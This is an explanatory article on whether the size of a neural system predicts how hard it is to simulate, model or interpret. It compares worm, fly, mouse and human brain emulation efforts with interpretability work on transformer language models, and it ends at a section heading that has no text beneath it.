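# Does network size predict how difficult a neural system is to model or interpret?

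## What is counted, and what makes a system difficult

The size of a neural system is a count of its parts. In a nervous system, the parts are neurons, the cells that carry signals, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. In an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind present-day AI, people usually count parameters, the numbers set during training. Many people assume that a larger count makes a system harder to run on a computer, predict or explain. Evidence on this comes from neuroscientists who try to reproduce whole brains and from AI researchers who try to work out how language models produce their answers.

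In 1986 the biologist John White and his colleagues published the wiring of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Almost four decades later, a researcher who builds worm simulations wrote in Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) that simulating the animal "remains an open problem". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable "black boxes", but researchers have since explained parts of language models with billions of parameters.

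### Neurons, synapses, weights and parameters

A neuron receives signals from other cells and sends its own depending on what arrives. In vertebrates that signal is usually a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse. Most of the worm's neurons seem to pass on a smoothly varying voltage instead. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases molecules that excite or inhibit the receiving one. Some neurons also exchange current directly through pores called gap junctions. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, anatomists slice a preserved nervous system into very thin sections, photograph them under an electron microscope and trace each cell from section to section.

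The artificial neuron began as a simplification of the biological one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias, an extra number that works like a threshold. The function f can be as simple as replacing negative numbers with zero. The weights and biases are the parameters. A layer is a set of neurons whose outputs become the inputs of the next layer. The number of parameters grows much faster than the number of neurons. For example, a layer of 3,072 neurons with 768 inputs each has 2,359,296 weights and only 3,072 biases.

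Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. A series of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, attention heads move information between lists. For each token's list, a head computes how much weight to give the lists of earlier tokens and adds in a mixture of their contents, so the list for "she" can include information from the list for "Maria". A block of artificial neurons then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

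No fixed number of parameters corresponds to one synapse, although both have to do with the strength of a connection. A parameter is one number, and anyone with the model's file can read it exactly. A synapse has a strength, a sign (it excites or inhibits), a delay, and a rise and decay over time, and its strength can shift with use. A careful model of one synapse therefore needs several parameters. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists quantities of this kind among the data still missing for large portions of the worm's nervous system. A model can also have fewer parameters than synapses, because two neurons often touch at many places and modellers commonly merge those contacts into a single weight that grows with the number of contacts. A transformer also uses the same parameters at every position in the text, whereas synapses are not reused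 in this way.

Biological and artificial neurons are not interchangeable either. The artificial neuron in the formula computes one sum and one function. A biological neuron has branches along which voltages travel, fade and combine, and its membrane holds many kinds of ion channels that open and close at different speeds. Zanichelli and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 worm model that covers 136 neurons, divides them into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, and includes 14 types of ion channel. Simulating one cell in such a model can take more arithmetic than computing a whole layer of a small artificial network.

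### How large the systems are

Even the simplest count, the number of neurons, varies between sources. Most give 302 for the worm, while Zanichelli and colleagues and Asterisk give 300. Both figures are for the hermaphrodite; the male has roughly 80 more.

Neuron counts for the fruit fly vary far more. Virtual Fly Brain's *How many neurons are in the fly brain?*, a page from a database of fly anatomy, attributes the differences to three choices: which part of the nervous system to include, which animal to use, and what to accept as a neuron in the reconstruction. The usual figure of 139,255 comes from the brain of one adult female and excludes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A male's brain and nerve cord together have 166,691 neurons. Another female's brain and cord have 155,916, with part of the visual system missing. The count for a single specimen can also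 change. Before further checking, the preprint gave 127,978 neurons for the brain now counted at 139,255. Counting cell nuclei, without a wiring map, gives 199,380 for the brain alone.

The table's figure for the fly's synapses comes from *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), an essay about a start-up's claim to have copied a fly into a computer. The mouse's neuron count comes from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The figures for the two artificial networks follow from their published designs. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and researchers still use it as a test case. The 7-billion-parameter example has the layout of Meta's Llama 2 7B, which is small compared with current commercial models.

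| System | Neurons | Synapses or parameters | Source and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302, or 300 | about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscle, 600 gap junctions | Zanichelli and colleagues; whole nervous system |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | no finished count | Zanichelli and colleagues; brain without spinal cord |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | more than 50 million synapses | Virtual Fly Brain and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*; one adult female, brain only |
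| Mouse | about 70 million | no whole-brain count; 523 million synapses in one cubic millimetre of cortex | Asimov Press and Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human | on the order of 100 billion | up to a quadrillion synapses | Asterisk; rough magnitudes |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 artificial neurons, 144 attention heads | 124 million parameters | 12 layers |
| 7-billion-parameter model | about 350,000 artificial neurons, 1,024 attention heads | about 7 billion parameters | 32 layers |

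The order of the rows depends on which column is used to rank them. GPT-2 small falls between the worm and the larval zebrafish by number of neurons, but it has more parameters than the fly has synapses. A statement such as "this model is bigger than a fly's brain" therefore means little unless it specifies what is being counted.

### Simulating, modelling, interpreting

"Difficult" needs the same care, because people attempt at least three different jobs on these systems.

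Simulating a network means running a given set of equations for it on a computer. The simulation succeeds if the equations fit in memory, the run finishes in acceptable time, and the results are correct for those equations, even if the equations are not true of any animal.

Modeling a system means finding equations and values that predict its behavior, including in conditions not used to fit them. According to Asterisk, a simulated worm on a simulated plate of agar should behave as a real one does on a real plate, respond in the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and not drift further from the real animal over time. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, proposed a test that includes memory. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, then scan both groups and build the models. Each simulated worm should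 respond as its original had learned to, and should be able to learn in the same way.

An emulation is a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but its answer to a question about a childhood memory missing from the diary will probably be made up, because the diary contains only a little of what was in the brain that produced it. They also require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons.

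Interpreting a network means explaining how it produces its behaviour, in an account that is shorter than the network and lets people predict and change what it does. Suppose the account is that a certain attention head carries the subject's name forward to the verb. Someone who knows only this should be able to predict which sentences the model will get wrong when that head is switched off (ablated). If those predictions are wrong, the account fails, even if it sounds sensible.

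Writers in this field use the word "simulation" for more than one of these tasks. Asterisk's standard for a good simulation is a test of a model, while Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word for programs that match a system's outputs without necessarily matching its causes. Some disagreements about whether anyone has "simulated" a worm or a fly are partly about what the word means.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) simulated the worm's connectome and connected it to a virtual fruit fly. They randomly mixed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The virtual fly walked, with joint angles and leg coordination much like those of real flies. The simulation works, but it is worthless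 as a model of either animal, since worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone use more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues point out that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's just as well. In the assessment published with the paper, the journal eLife rates the evidence for this basic claim as solid but recommends more extensive analyses.

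For artificial networks, the difficulty is instead in interpretation. Running a copy of a language model's parameter file reproduces the original's behaviour in every condition, so nobody has to solve the modelling problem. The puzzle of the worm and the language model therefore compares a failure to model the worm with a partial success at interpreting the language model.

### The worm argument

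Jeff Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011), a short review on the discussion forum LessWrong, made the worm a standard example in arguments about brain emulation. Kaufman wanted to judge progress towards emulating a human brain, which was too remote to measure directly. The worm seemed a fair proxy because its wiring had been public for 25 years and computers had been able to handle 302 neurons for at least as long. He found only three projects that had tried to combine the available research into a complete simulation, one at the University of Oregon and two in Japan. None had got far, and all had filled gaps with guesswork, genetic algorithms or other artificial sources. Kaufman had expected to find successes, and he concluded that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away.

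In the comments, Kaufman explained his arithmetic. He assumed that the worm would take another ten years, for a total of 35, and that it would take a hundredth of the discovery and innovation that a person would. He also assumed that early success would attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold. That gives 35 × 100 / 10, or 350 years, with what he called "very wide error bars". One reader objected to the method, citing the Human Genome Project, where most of the real work had gone into developing the right techniques and the rest went quickly. Kaufman replied that even a finished worm would represent only about one percent of the work on methods.

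David Dalrymple, who was then starting his own worm project at MIT, predicted much faster progress in the same discussion. He gave a 76 percent chance of a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system by June 2014, and a 99.8 percent chance of one by the start of 2020. Neither prediction came true, and according to Asterisk he gave up the project in 2012. In 2014, news stories claimed that an open-source group called OpenWorm had uploaded a worm into a robot. Kaufman replied in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* that the connection weights in all the existing simulations were fixed, so the simulated worms could not learn as real ones do, and that nobody had measured the weights in a real worm.

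A later LessWrong post, from 2021, was titled *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*. A reader there asked whether the original map could yet run a simulated worm body. Someone answered that the physicist Andrew Leifer was almost there, having measured how activity spreads through the worm's head, but had not yet demonstrated behaviour. BAAIWorm has since reproduced the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical, but it models 136 neurons, less than half of the animal's and well short of the 90 percent threshold. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* still estimated that re-creating a small animal's brain function was several years away.

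Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes critics who now argue that there is little hope of emulating anything bigger than the worm, because its wiring diagram has been available since 1986 and there is still no convincing digital worm. This argument assumes that difficulty grows with size. People who doubt that assumption cite the same history to argue that the number of neurons cannot be what makes the job hard, since no one has yet succeeded with only 302.

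### Three views of size

The argument that difficulty rises with size rests on interactions. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012), argues that living systems contain large numbers of very different components, which affect one another across scales from nanometres to metres and from microseconds to years. Even counting only pairs, n parts have n(n − 1)/2 possible interactions, which makes 45,451 for the worm's neurons and about 9.7 billion for those of the fly's brain. The fly has some 460 times as many neurons as the worm, but more than 200,000 times as many pairs. Koch allows that modules could make such a system easier to study, and Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* explains how, using electronic circuits. If parts form modules, an investigator can treat each module as one unit and study the interactions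 between units. A thousand parts make 499,500 pairs, but ten separate modules of a hundred parts make only 49,500 pairs inside the modules and 45 between them. It is much less clear for a brain than for a circuit board whether the parts divide this neatly, and into how many modules.

Kaufman held a more practical version of this view. He thought methods developed on the worm would not carry over to people, because the worm is transparent, is thin enough for chemicals to reach all its neurons at once, has few enough inputs and outputs to characterise fully, has fixed wiring and learns little. He agreed that this was not strong evidence.

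Others think a property other than size matters more. One reader of Kaufman's review placed most of the difficulty inside the individual cell, where much of what affects a neuron's firing is still unknown, and considered this basically independent of the number of neurons. The timing of the first emulations could test this view. If complicated wiring is the main difficulty, the first human emulation should come long after the first worm emulation. If the main difficulty is inside the cell, nobody will emulate a worm until emulations of larger brains are also close. Dalrymple stressed missing information instead. He likened a connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but not the components, and he wanted thousands of experiments that disturb single neurons and record the effect on the rest.

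Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording make a similar case in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025). They argue that measuring how disturbing each neuron affects every other neuron would make a simulation possible. They recommend the worm for this because it is small enough for an experimenter to control and image every neuron. Size therefore matters in their argument through its effect on access. The interpretability company Goodfire also emphasises access when discussing language models. Its *On optimism for interpretability* notes that researchers already have every weight and activation, so nothing about the network is hidden from them the way a living synapse is.

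The least intuitive position is that larger networks can be easier to model. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues this for brains. In a nervous system of about a hundred neurons, each neuron is a specialist, and a model that gets a few of them wrong fails to reproduce the behaviour. At a hundred thousand, neurons are more interchangeable and behaviour depends more on the pattern of connections, so crude models of single cells may be good enough. Another reader objected that redundancy protects only against independent errors. A mistake about a signalling pathway that every cell shares would disrupt the whole network at once, as a minute dose of LSD does to a human brain. The reader added that some systems in large brains depend on relatively few neurons.

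For artificial networks the idea goes back to Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research. Evan Hubinger described his view in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah expected ease of interpretation to follow a curve as models become more capable. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because they have confused abstractions, half-formed concepts that match nothing a person would recognise. Still stronger models should be easier because they form crisp concepts like those people use, until at some point beyond human ability the concepts become alien. A later post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, is named after the dip in the middle of this curve and records an exchange with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Nanda doubted that language models have such a valley, since single-layer transformers are easier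 to interpret than large ones, "completely unlike images". The reply in the post was that Olah's curve allows for this if single-layer transformers are simple enough to come before the dip.

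## Computing, mapping and recording costs

Studying a nervous system takes computer time, memory, microscope time and hours of people checking images. If size predicts any kind of difficulty, it should predict how much of these resources a study needs, since the total for each is the number of parts multiplied by the amount used per part. Anatomists know the number of parts fairly well, but the amount used per part is much less certain and varies between animals and between styles of model.

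### Running the equations

To simulate a network in real time, a computer has to work through one second of activity in one second. Two products give a first estimate of the hardware:

operations per second = neurons × operations per neuron per second

memory = neurons × bytes per neuron

An operation here is one addition or multiplication, and a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues assume about 70 million neurons, each needing 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The full model would need 0.02 to 0.28 petaFLOP/s, which they round to about 0.1, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. The ranges cover two kinds of model, one that treats a neuron as a single point and one that divides it into five compartments.

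At the same figures per neuron, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would require 26 to 344 petaFLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. A fly's brain would require 2 to 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary gaming computer has. For decades, computers have been powerful enough to simulate the worm's neurons. According to Max Schons's essay for Asimov Press, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, enough for six worms.

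Memory limits a mouse brain simulation more than arithmetic does. One Blackwell Ultra, a recent graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia, can do the arithmetic alone, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory, and storing the network's state would take four to eight of these GPUs.

Moving the data is harder still. Most simulators advance in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds. At every step, the processor fetches the state of each neuron and synapse from memory, performs a few operations on it and writes the result back, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. When a network fills more than one chip, spikes also have to travel between chips, and the receiving chip may be unable to start its next step until they arrive. The problem has grown worse because peak arithmetic speed has risen about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has risen only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links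 between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates compound to factors of about 240, 10 and 5.

Synapses cause most of the traffic. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, explain that a supercomputer can easily update each neuron independently, but that the cost of communication through the synapses soon exceeds the cost of the neurons. A better formula therefore counts both:

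operations per second = neurons × (cost of a neuron + synapses per neuron × cost of a synapse)

The worm has about 17 chemical synapses per neuron and the fly's brain about 360. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that anatomists have imaged has more than 4,000, and rough estimates for the human brain go up to 10,000. From worm to human, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about 300 million and the number of synapses by up to 200 billion. Someone who extrapolates from neuron count alone will underestimate the resources needed to study a large brain.

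An event-driven simulator avoids much of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Neurons in the human cortex often fire only 0.5 to 4 times a second, so in a simulation with 10,000 steps per simulated second, a typical synapse transmits a spike in at most four of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven updating can cut the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude. It saves less computation in dense networks that fire a lot, and it is poorly suited to models with continuously changing ion channels. The simulator also has to keep the state of every synapse in memory, even when the synapse is inactive.

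### The price of detail

These estimates depend on the choice of neuron model. The simplest common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has one variable, voltage. Incoming current raises the voltage, which leaks away over time, and the neuron spikes and resets when the voltage crosses a threshold. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for recovery and can reproduce bursts and other firing patterns. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, derived from experiments on a squid's giant nerve fibre, has separate equations for the sodium and potassium channels that produce a spike. Modellers can also divide a cell into compartments, each with its own set of these equations.

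The table applies the operation counts that Zanichelli and colleagues collected to the mouse's 70 million neurons and leaves out the synapses. The Hodgkin–Huxley rows use a rounded figure of 1,000 operations per compartment.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second, 70 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 0.3 to 2.8 trillion |
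| Izhikevich, with coarse time steps | 10 to 40 | 0.7 to 2.8 trillion |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | about 1,000 | 70 trillion |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | about 5,000 | 350 trillion |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 100 compartments | about 100,000 | 7,000 trillion |

Between the first row and the last, the cost rises at least 2,500-fold with no change in the number of neurons. A mouse's brain has only about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's. Published estimates for one animal can also differ widely. Schons, who also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, estimates 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for the mouse in his essay for Asimov Press. This is 50 to 100 times the report's figure, although both give the same memory requirement, 1 to 2 terabytes.

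Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) gives a much wider range of estimates for the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, depending on the level of detail. A network of simple spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and a model with compartments and ion channels about 10²². Still more detailed models would include the cell's metabolism, then its proteins, then the states of protein complexes. Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the estimates as running from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. That is a difference of 15 orders of magnitude for the same brain, larger than the difference of fewer than nine between the neuron counts of the worm and a human.

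Nobody knows which level of detail is sufficient. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much a simple neuron model might leave out. They used a detailed simulation of one pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex, with its branches, ion channels and more than a thousand synapses. They fed it random input and trained artificial networks to predict from the same input, millisecond by millisecond, when the cell would spike. A close match required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed the cell's NMDA receptors, which are synaptic receptors that pass more current when the membrane around them is already active, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

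So a single weighted sum is a poor approximation of this cell, largely because of what its branches do. But the target was itself a simulation, so the result depends on how accurate that simulation is. A model of a whole brain also may not need to reproduce every cell's activity to the millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that two to five compartments are enough to capture many of the effects of branches, which would put the computation required near the fourth row of the table.

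In artificial networks this choice is already made, so size predicts very well how much computation and memory they need to run. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it processes. That is about 250 million operations per token for GPT-2 small and 14 billion for the 7-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the two models occupy about 250 megabytes and 14 gigabytes. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation they need but not the memory.

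### The largest simulations so far

The Allen Institute announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* (2025). The Institute's researchers and Tadashi Yamazaki's group ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer capable of more than 400 petaFLOP/s. The simulation has nine to ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. It divides each neuron's branches into many compartments and tracks the voltage and flow of ions in them. The Institute's databases provided the cells' properties and the blueprint for their connections.

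The announcement calls this a technical milestone but gives no speed relative to real time and no comparison with recordings from a mouse. For now, the run is evidence only about simulating a cortex, not about modelling one. Six months later, the Allen Institute still wrote in its overview of brain emulation that scientists had models of certain regions of the mouse brain, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons.

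That column is about forty times smaller than the Fugaku cortex, and researchers have tested it much more thoroughly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the 2020 model as having about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. The team that built it showed it moving stripes and compared its firing rates and its orientation and direction preferences with recordings from live mice. A 2023 study found that the currents at different depths of the model did not match recordings. Adjusting connection weights and adding feedback connections improved the match. Correcting a model this way requires recordings, which are far easier to get for one column than for a whole cortex.

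The largest attempt to simulate the human brain, published in 2024 by Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China, modeled 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 224 terabytes, or less than five bytes per synapse. Wang and Aimone explain that Lu's team limited congestion by letting GPUs within a group exchange data directly and sending traffic between groups through a forwarding node. Lu's team also overlapped sending, computing and receiving. The simulation still ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slowest speed, simulating five minutes of brain activity takes about ten hours.

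The model's wiring was largely guesswork, because brain scans gave only the density of neurons and the probability of connections for blocks of tissue three millimetres on a side, which contain nearly two million neurons on average. The model also has fewer than 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

Lu's team checked the model against functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They tuned the parameters to recordings of a person judging images. The simulated signal correlated with the real one at above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and at 0.75 across the cortex. The model also predicted people's emotional ratings of the images, with a correlation of 0.655. The tuning partly explains the match in blood signals. Since functional MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, a good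 match is no evidence that any simulated cell behaves like a real one.

An earlier simulation shows that speed depends only loosely on the number of neurons. Yamazaki's group modelled the human cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, on Japan's K computer. Their network had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, about a ninth as many as Lu's. K also had roughly a ninth of the computing power that Lu's team used, so computing power per synapse was similar. Even so, the cerebellum model ran 578 times slower than real time, roughly five to nine times slower than Lu's model. The two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but hardware and software evidently matter as well as size.

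Wang and Aimone estimate that Lu's team simulated about a tenth of the brain's synapses with about a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine, which performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. The largest existing computers are therefore roughly big enough to simulate every synapse. Wang and Aimone expect simulations to need more computation mainly as they become more detailed. Learning, randomness in the synapses and realistic neuron branches would all add computation at the same network size, and branches and learning might eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses.

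### Making the map

Simple multiplication also gives a first estimate of the storage needed for a connectome's images. To make out synapses, a microscope has to record the tissue in voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres on a side. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ of them. At two bytes each, the images fill about one exabyte, or a million terabytes. Images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least 2,000 times as much. For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025.

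Storage depends on volume, which correlates fairly well with neuron count. The images take up about 14 gigabytes per neuron in the mouse, 13 to 40 in the worm (counting its whole body) and 23 to 33 in a human. The larval zebrafish is the exception, at less than 2. Coarser resolution reduces storage. With 25-nanometre voxels, the mouse images take up 64 petabytes instead of an exabyte. Compression can reduce electron microscope images by up to 128 times without spoiling later neuron tracing.

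Mapping costs have tracked network size much less closely. A larval zebrafish has more than 300 times as many neurons as the worm, but mapping its brain costs only about twice as much. In 2025 dollars, the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. John White and his colleagues had a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, which could not handle the work, so they traced the cells on printed micrographs with coloured pens. The project took 15 years. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, or $10 million for a brain of 100,000 neurons.

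Software made most of the difference. Programs now trace each neuron from image to image, but they sometimes break one cell into pieces or join two cells into one. People have to find and correct these errors, and this proofreading has become the main expense. Proofreading time depends heavily on the cell's shape. According to Schons's essay for Asimov Press, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. At those rates, the fly's 139,255 neurons would take up to 70,000 hours. The mouse has about 500 times as many neurons, 70 million, and they would take at least 2.8 billion hours, about 40,000 times as much labour.

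The real ratio is probably lower, because the 40 hours applies to pyramidal cells, which are among the hardest to trace. Proofreading is still the largest cost in every budget for a mouse connectome. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 to $300 million and proofreading $7 to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues give a looser estimate of over $1 billion for proofreading. In the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, people have fully corrected only about 2 percent of the neurons.

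Newer software may remove much of this labour. PATHFINDER, a system from Google Research, generates possible ways to join fragments of neurons, then uses a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked cells to score how plausible each result looks. Its developers report that it makes proofreading 84 times faster, which would cut the 40 hours to about half an hour, roughly what a fly neuron takes now. The result comes from a preprint and was obtained with high-quality images, so it may not hold for other datasets. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make cells easier to tell apart by giving neurons different combinations of proteins. These act as barcodes that let a program match two pieces of the same cell across a gap. In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with the barcodes than with single-colour labelling.

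Large projects have an advantage because each neuron that a person corrects becomes a training example for the next version of the software, which makes later corrections cheaper. If the software eventually needs no human correction, cost should scale with volume again. Schons uses this reasoning when he estimates the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and multiplies by about a thousand to get a hundred billion for the first human one. Microscope time already scales with volume. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years, while imaging a human brain within a decade would take around 30,000.

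### Recording from living brains

Anatomists can take as long as they need to map dead tissue, but researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. Larger networks are not always harder to record. Researchers have recorded about 80 percent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish at once, but only about half of the worm's 302, even though the zebrafish has far more neurons.

Both results come from calcium imaging. Researchers engineer neurons to produce a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, and film the glow through a microscope. The method works if the microscope can capture every cell and the software can track each one between frames. The larval zebrafish suits this method very well because it is transparent and its brain is less than a millimetre long. For about its first fifteen days it breathes through its skin, so experimenters can fix its head in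 a gel without paralysing or anaesthetising it.

The worm is also transparent and has few neurons, but it is still hard to record, partly because it bends. While it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and its body twists into circles and omega shapes that, according to Schons, no current algorithm can follow. Recording only the head misses about half of the neurons. Schons says the best recordings capture about half the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in worms that move freely. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a better result for moving worms, a 2023 study that recorded about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 animals.

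Imaging more of the zebrafish brain means imaging each cell less often. The microscope returns to each cell about once a second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond directly to a cell's voltage, has reached 200 frames per second in zebrafish. But it covered only a quarter to a third of the brain, and the published data come from a single fish.

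In larger animals, size matters again because much of the brain is too deep to image. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In mice, this allows recordings of about a million neurons, between 1 and 2 percent of the brain. In humans, surgeons have inserted thin silicon probes during operations and recorded up to about 100 neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain, although they see no such physical barrier to mapping one.

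Researchers will therefore have to infer much of what neurons do in large brains from their structure. Some evidence suggests this is possible. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same tissue under an electron microscope and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning more such rules in the worm, the fly and the zebrafish, where researchers can hope to collect both the map and the activity, and then applying them to mammals.

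### Complete access to artificial networks

Interpretability researcher Chris Olah argued in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note on his website, that artificial networks are much easier to study than brains, mainly because researchers have access to the weights and activations, an advantage Goodfire also emphasises. They can read the activity of every neuron, without noise, for as many inputs as they like. They can also switch off any unit and run the same input again, or calculate an input that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible.

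Olah also pointed out that because weights are reused, there are fewer distinct neurons to explain than the total number of neurons. Laboratories everywhere can study the same network, which biologists cannot do even with the worm, because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex.

None of these advantages depends on a network being small. One run of the 7-billion-parameter model gives the values of about 350,000 neurons for every token, several times the number of cells anyone has recorded in a zebrafish. But Olah's comparison is about collecting data, and it does not show how much work it takes to turn complete data into an explanation, or how fast that work grows with the number of units.

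Experiments on combinations of units also become impractical as networks grow. Switching off each of the 1,024 attention heads in the 7-billion-parameter model takes 1,024 runs per input. Testing every pair of heads takes 523,776 runs, and testing every pair of neurons takes about 61 billion. Researchers therefore have to guess which combinations matter, much as neuroscientists do. The results can also mislead them, because switching off a unit may put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

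Finally, only people who have a model's weights have complete access to it. The companies behind most leading commercial models keep the weights private. Outside researchers can give such a model text and read its replies, which is about as much access as a psychologist has to a volunteer.

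## Small nervous systems that are still hard to model

Modellers have had the worm's wiring, and enough computing power to simulate its neurons, for decades, but they lack the values that go into the equations. They face a related problem in an even smaller system, the roughly 30 neurons that drive the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, where an enormous number of different combinations of values produce the right behaviour.

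### What the worm's connectome leaves out

One common type of worm model, found for example in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, treats each neuron as a single compartment with a voltage V that changes smoothly. In outline:

C · dV/dt = leak + channel currents + Σ g · s · (E − V) + Σ h · (V′ − V)

C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the membrane stores per volt. The sum with g covers the chemical synapses onto the cell, where g is the strength of a synapse, s is how active the sending side is, and E is the voltage towards which the synapse pushes the cell. A synapse with a high E excites the cell, and one with a low E inhibits it. The sum with h covers the gap junctions, where the current depends on the difference between the cell's voltage and its neighbour's, V′.

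The connectome determines which terms appear in the two sums, and the number of contacts between two cells gives a rough idea of g and h. Everything else in the equation has to come from other experiments or from guesswork.

Whether a synapse excites or inhibits, known as its sign, depends on the transmitter that one cell releases and the receptor on the other, and electron microscope images rarely reveal either. In *Optimal synaptic signaling connectome for locomotory behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Rakowski and Karbowski (2017) name this gap as one of the main reasons why three decades of wiring data had contributed so little to explaining the worm's behaviour. They tried to work out the signs in a circuit of seven neurons that helps control crawling. Seven neurons can have up to 42 one-way connections, and if each can be excitatory or inhibitory, there are about 4.4 trillion combinations.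 They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and varies them to make the next.

To measure a cell's capacitance and ion channels directly, an experimenter has to attach a fine electrode to it, a technique called patch clamping. According to Asterisk, the practical limit is about three neurons at a time. Results from one neuron may not hold for another. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List*, a bibliography from the open-source worm project, includes a 2018 study in which a smell neuron called AWA fired all-or-none spikes, unlike most of the worm's neurons. Another entry, from 2012, concerns a neuron with separate calcium signals in different parts of the cell, which a single-compartment model cannot represent.

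White's group pieced together the original wiring diagram from five worms, so it does not describe any one animal. The same neuron can differ between worms in its size and in how much charge it holds. A modeller who combines this diagram with electrical measurements from other worms may therefore produce a combination that would not work in any of them.

### Stimulating neurons one at a time

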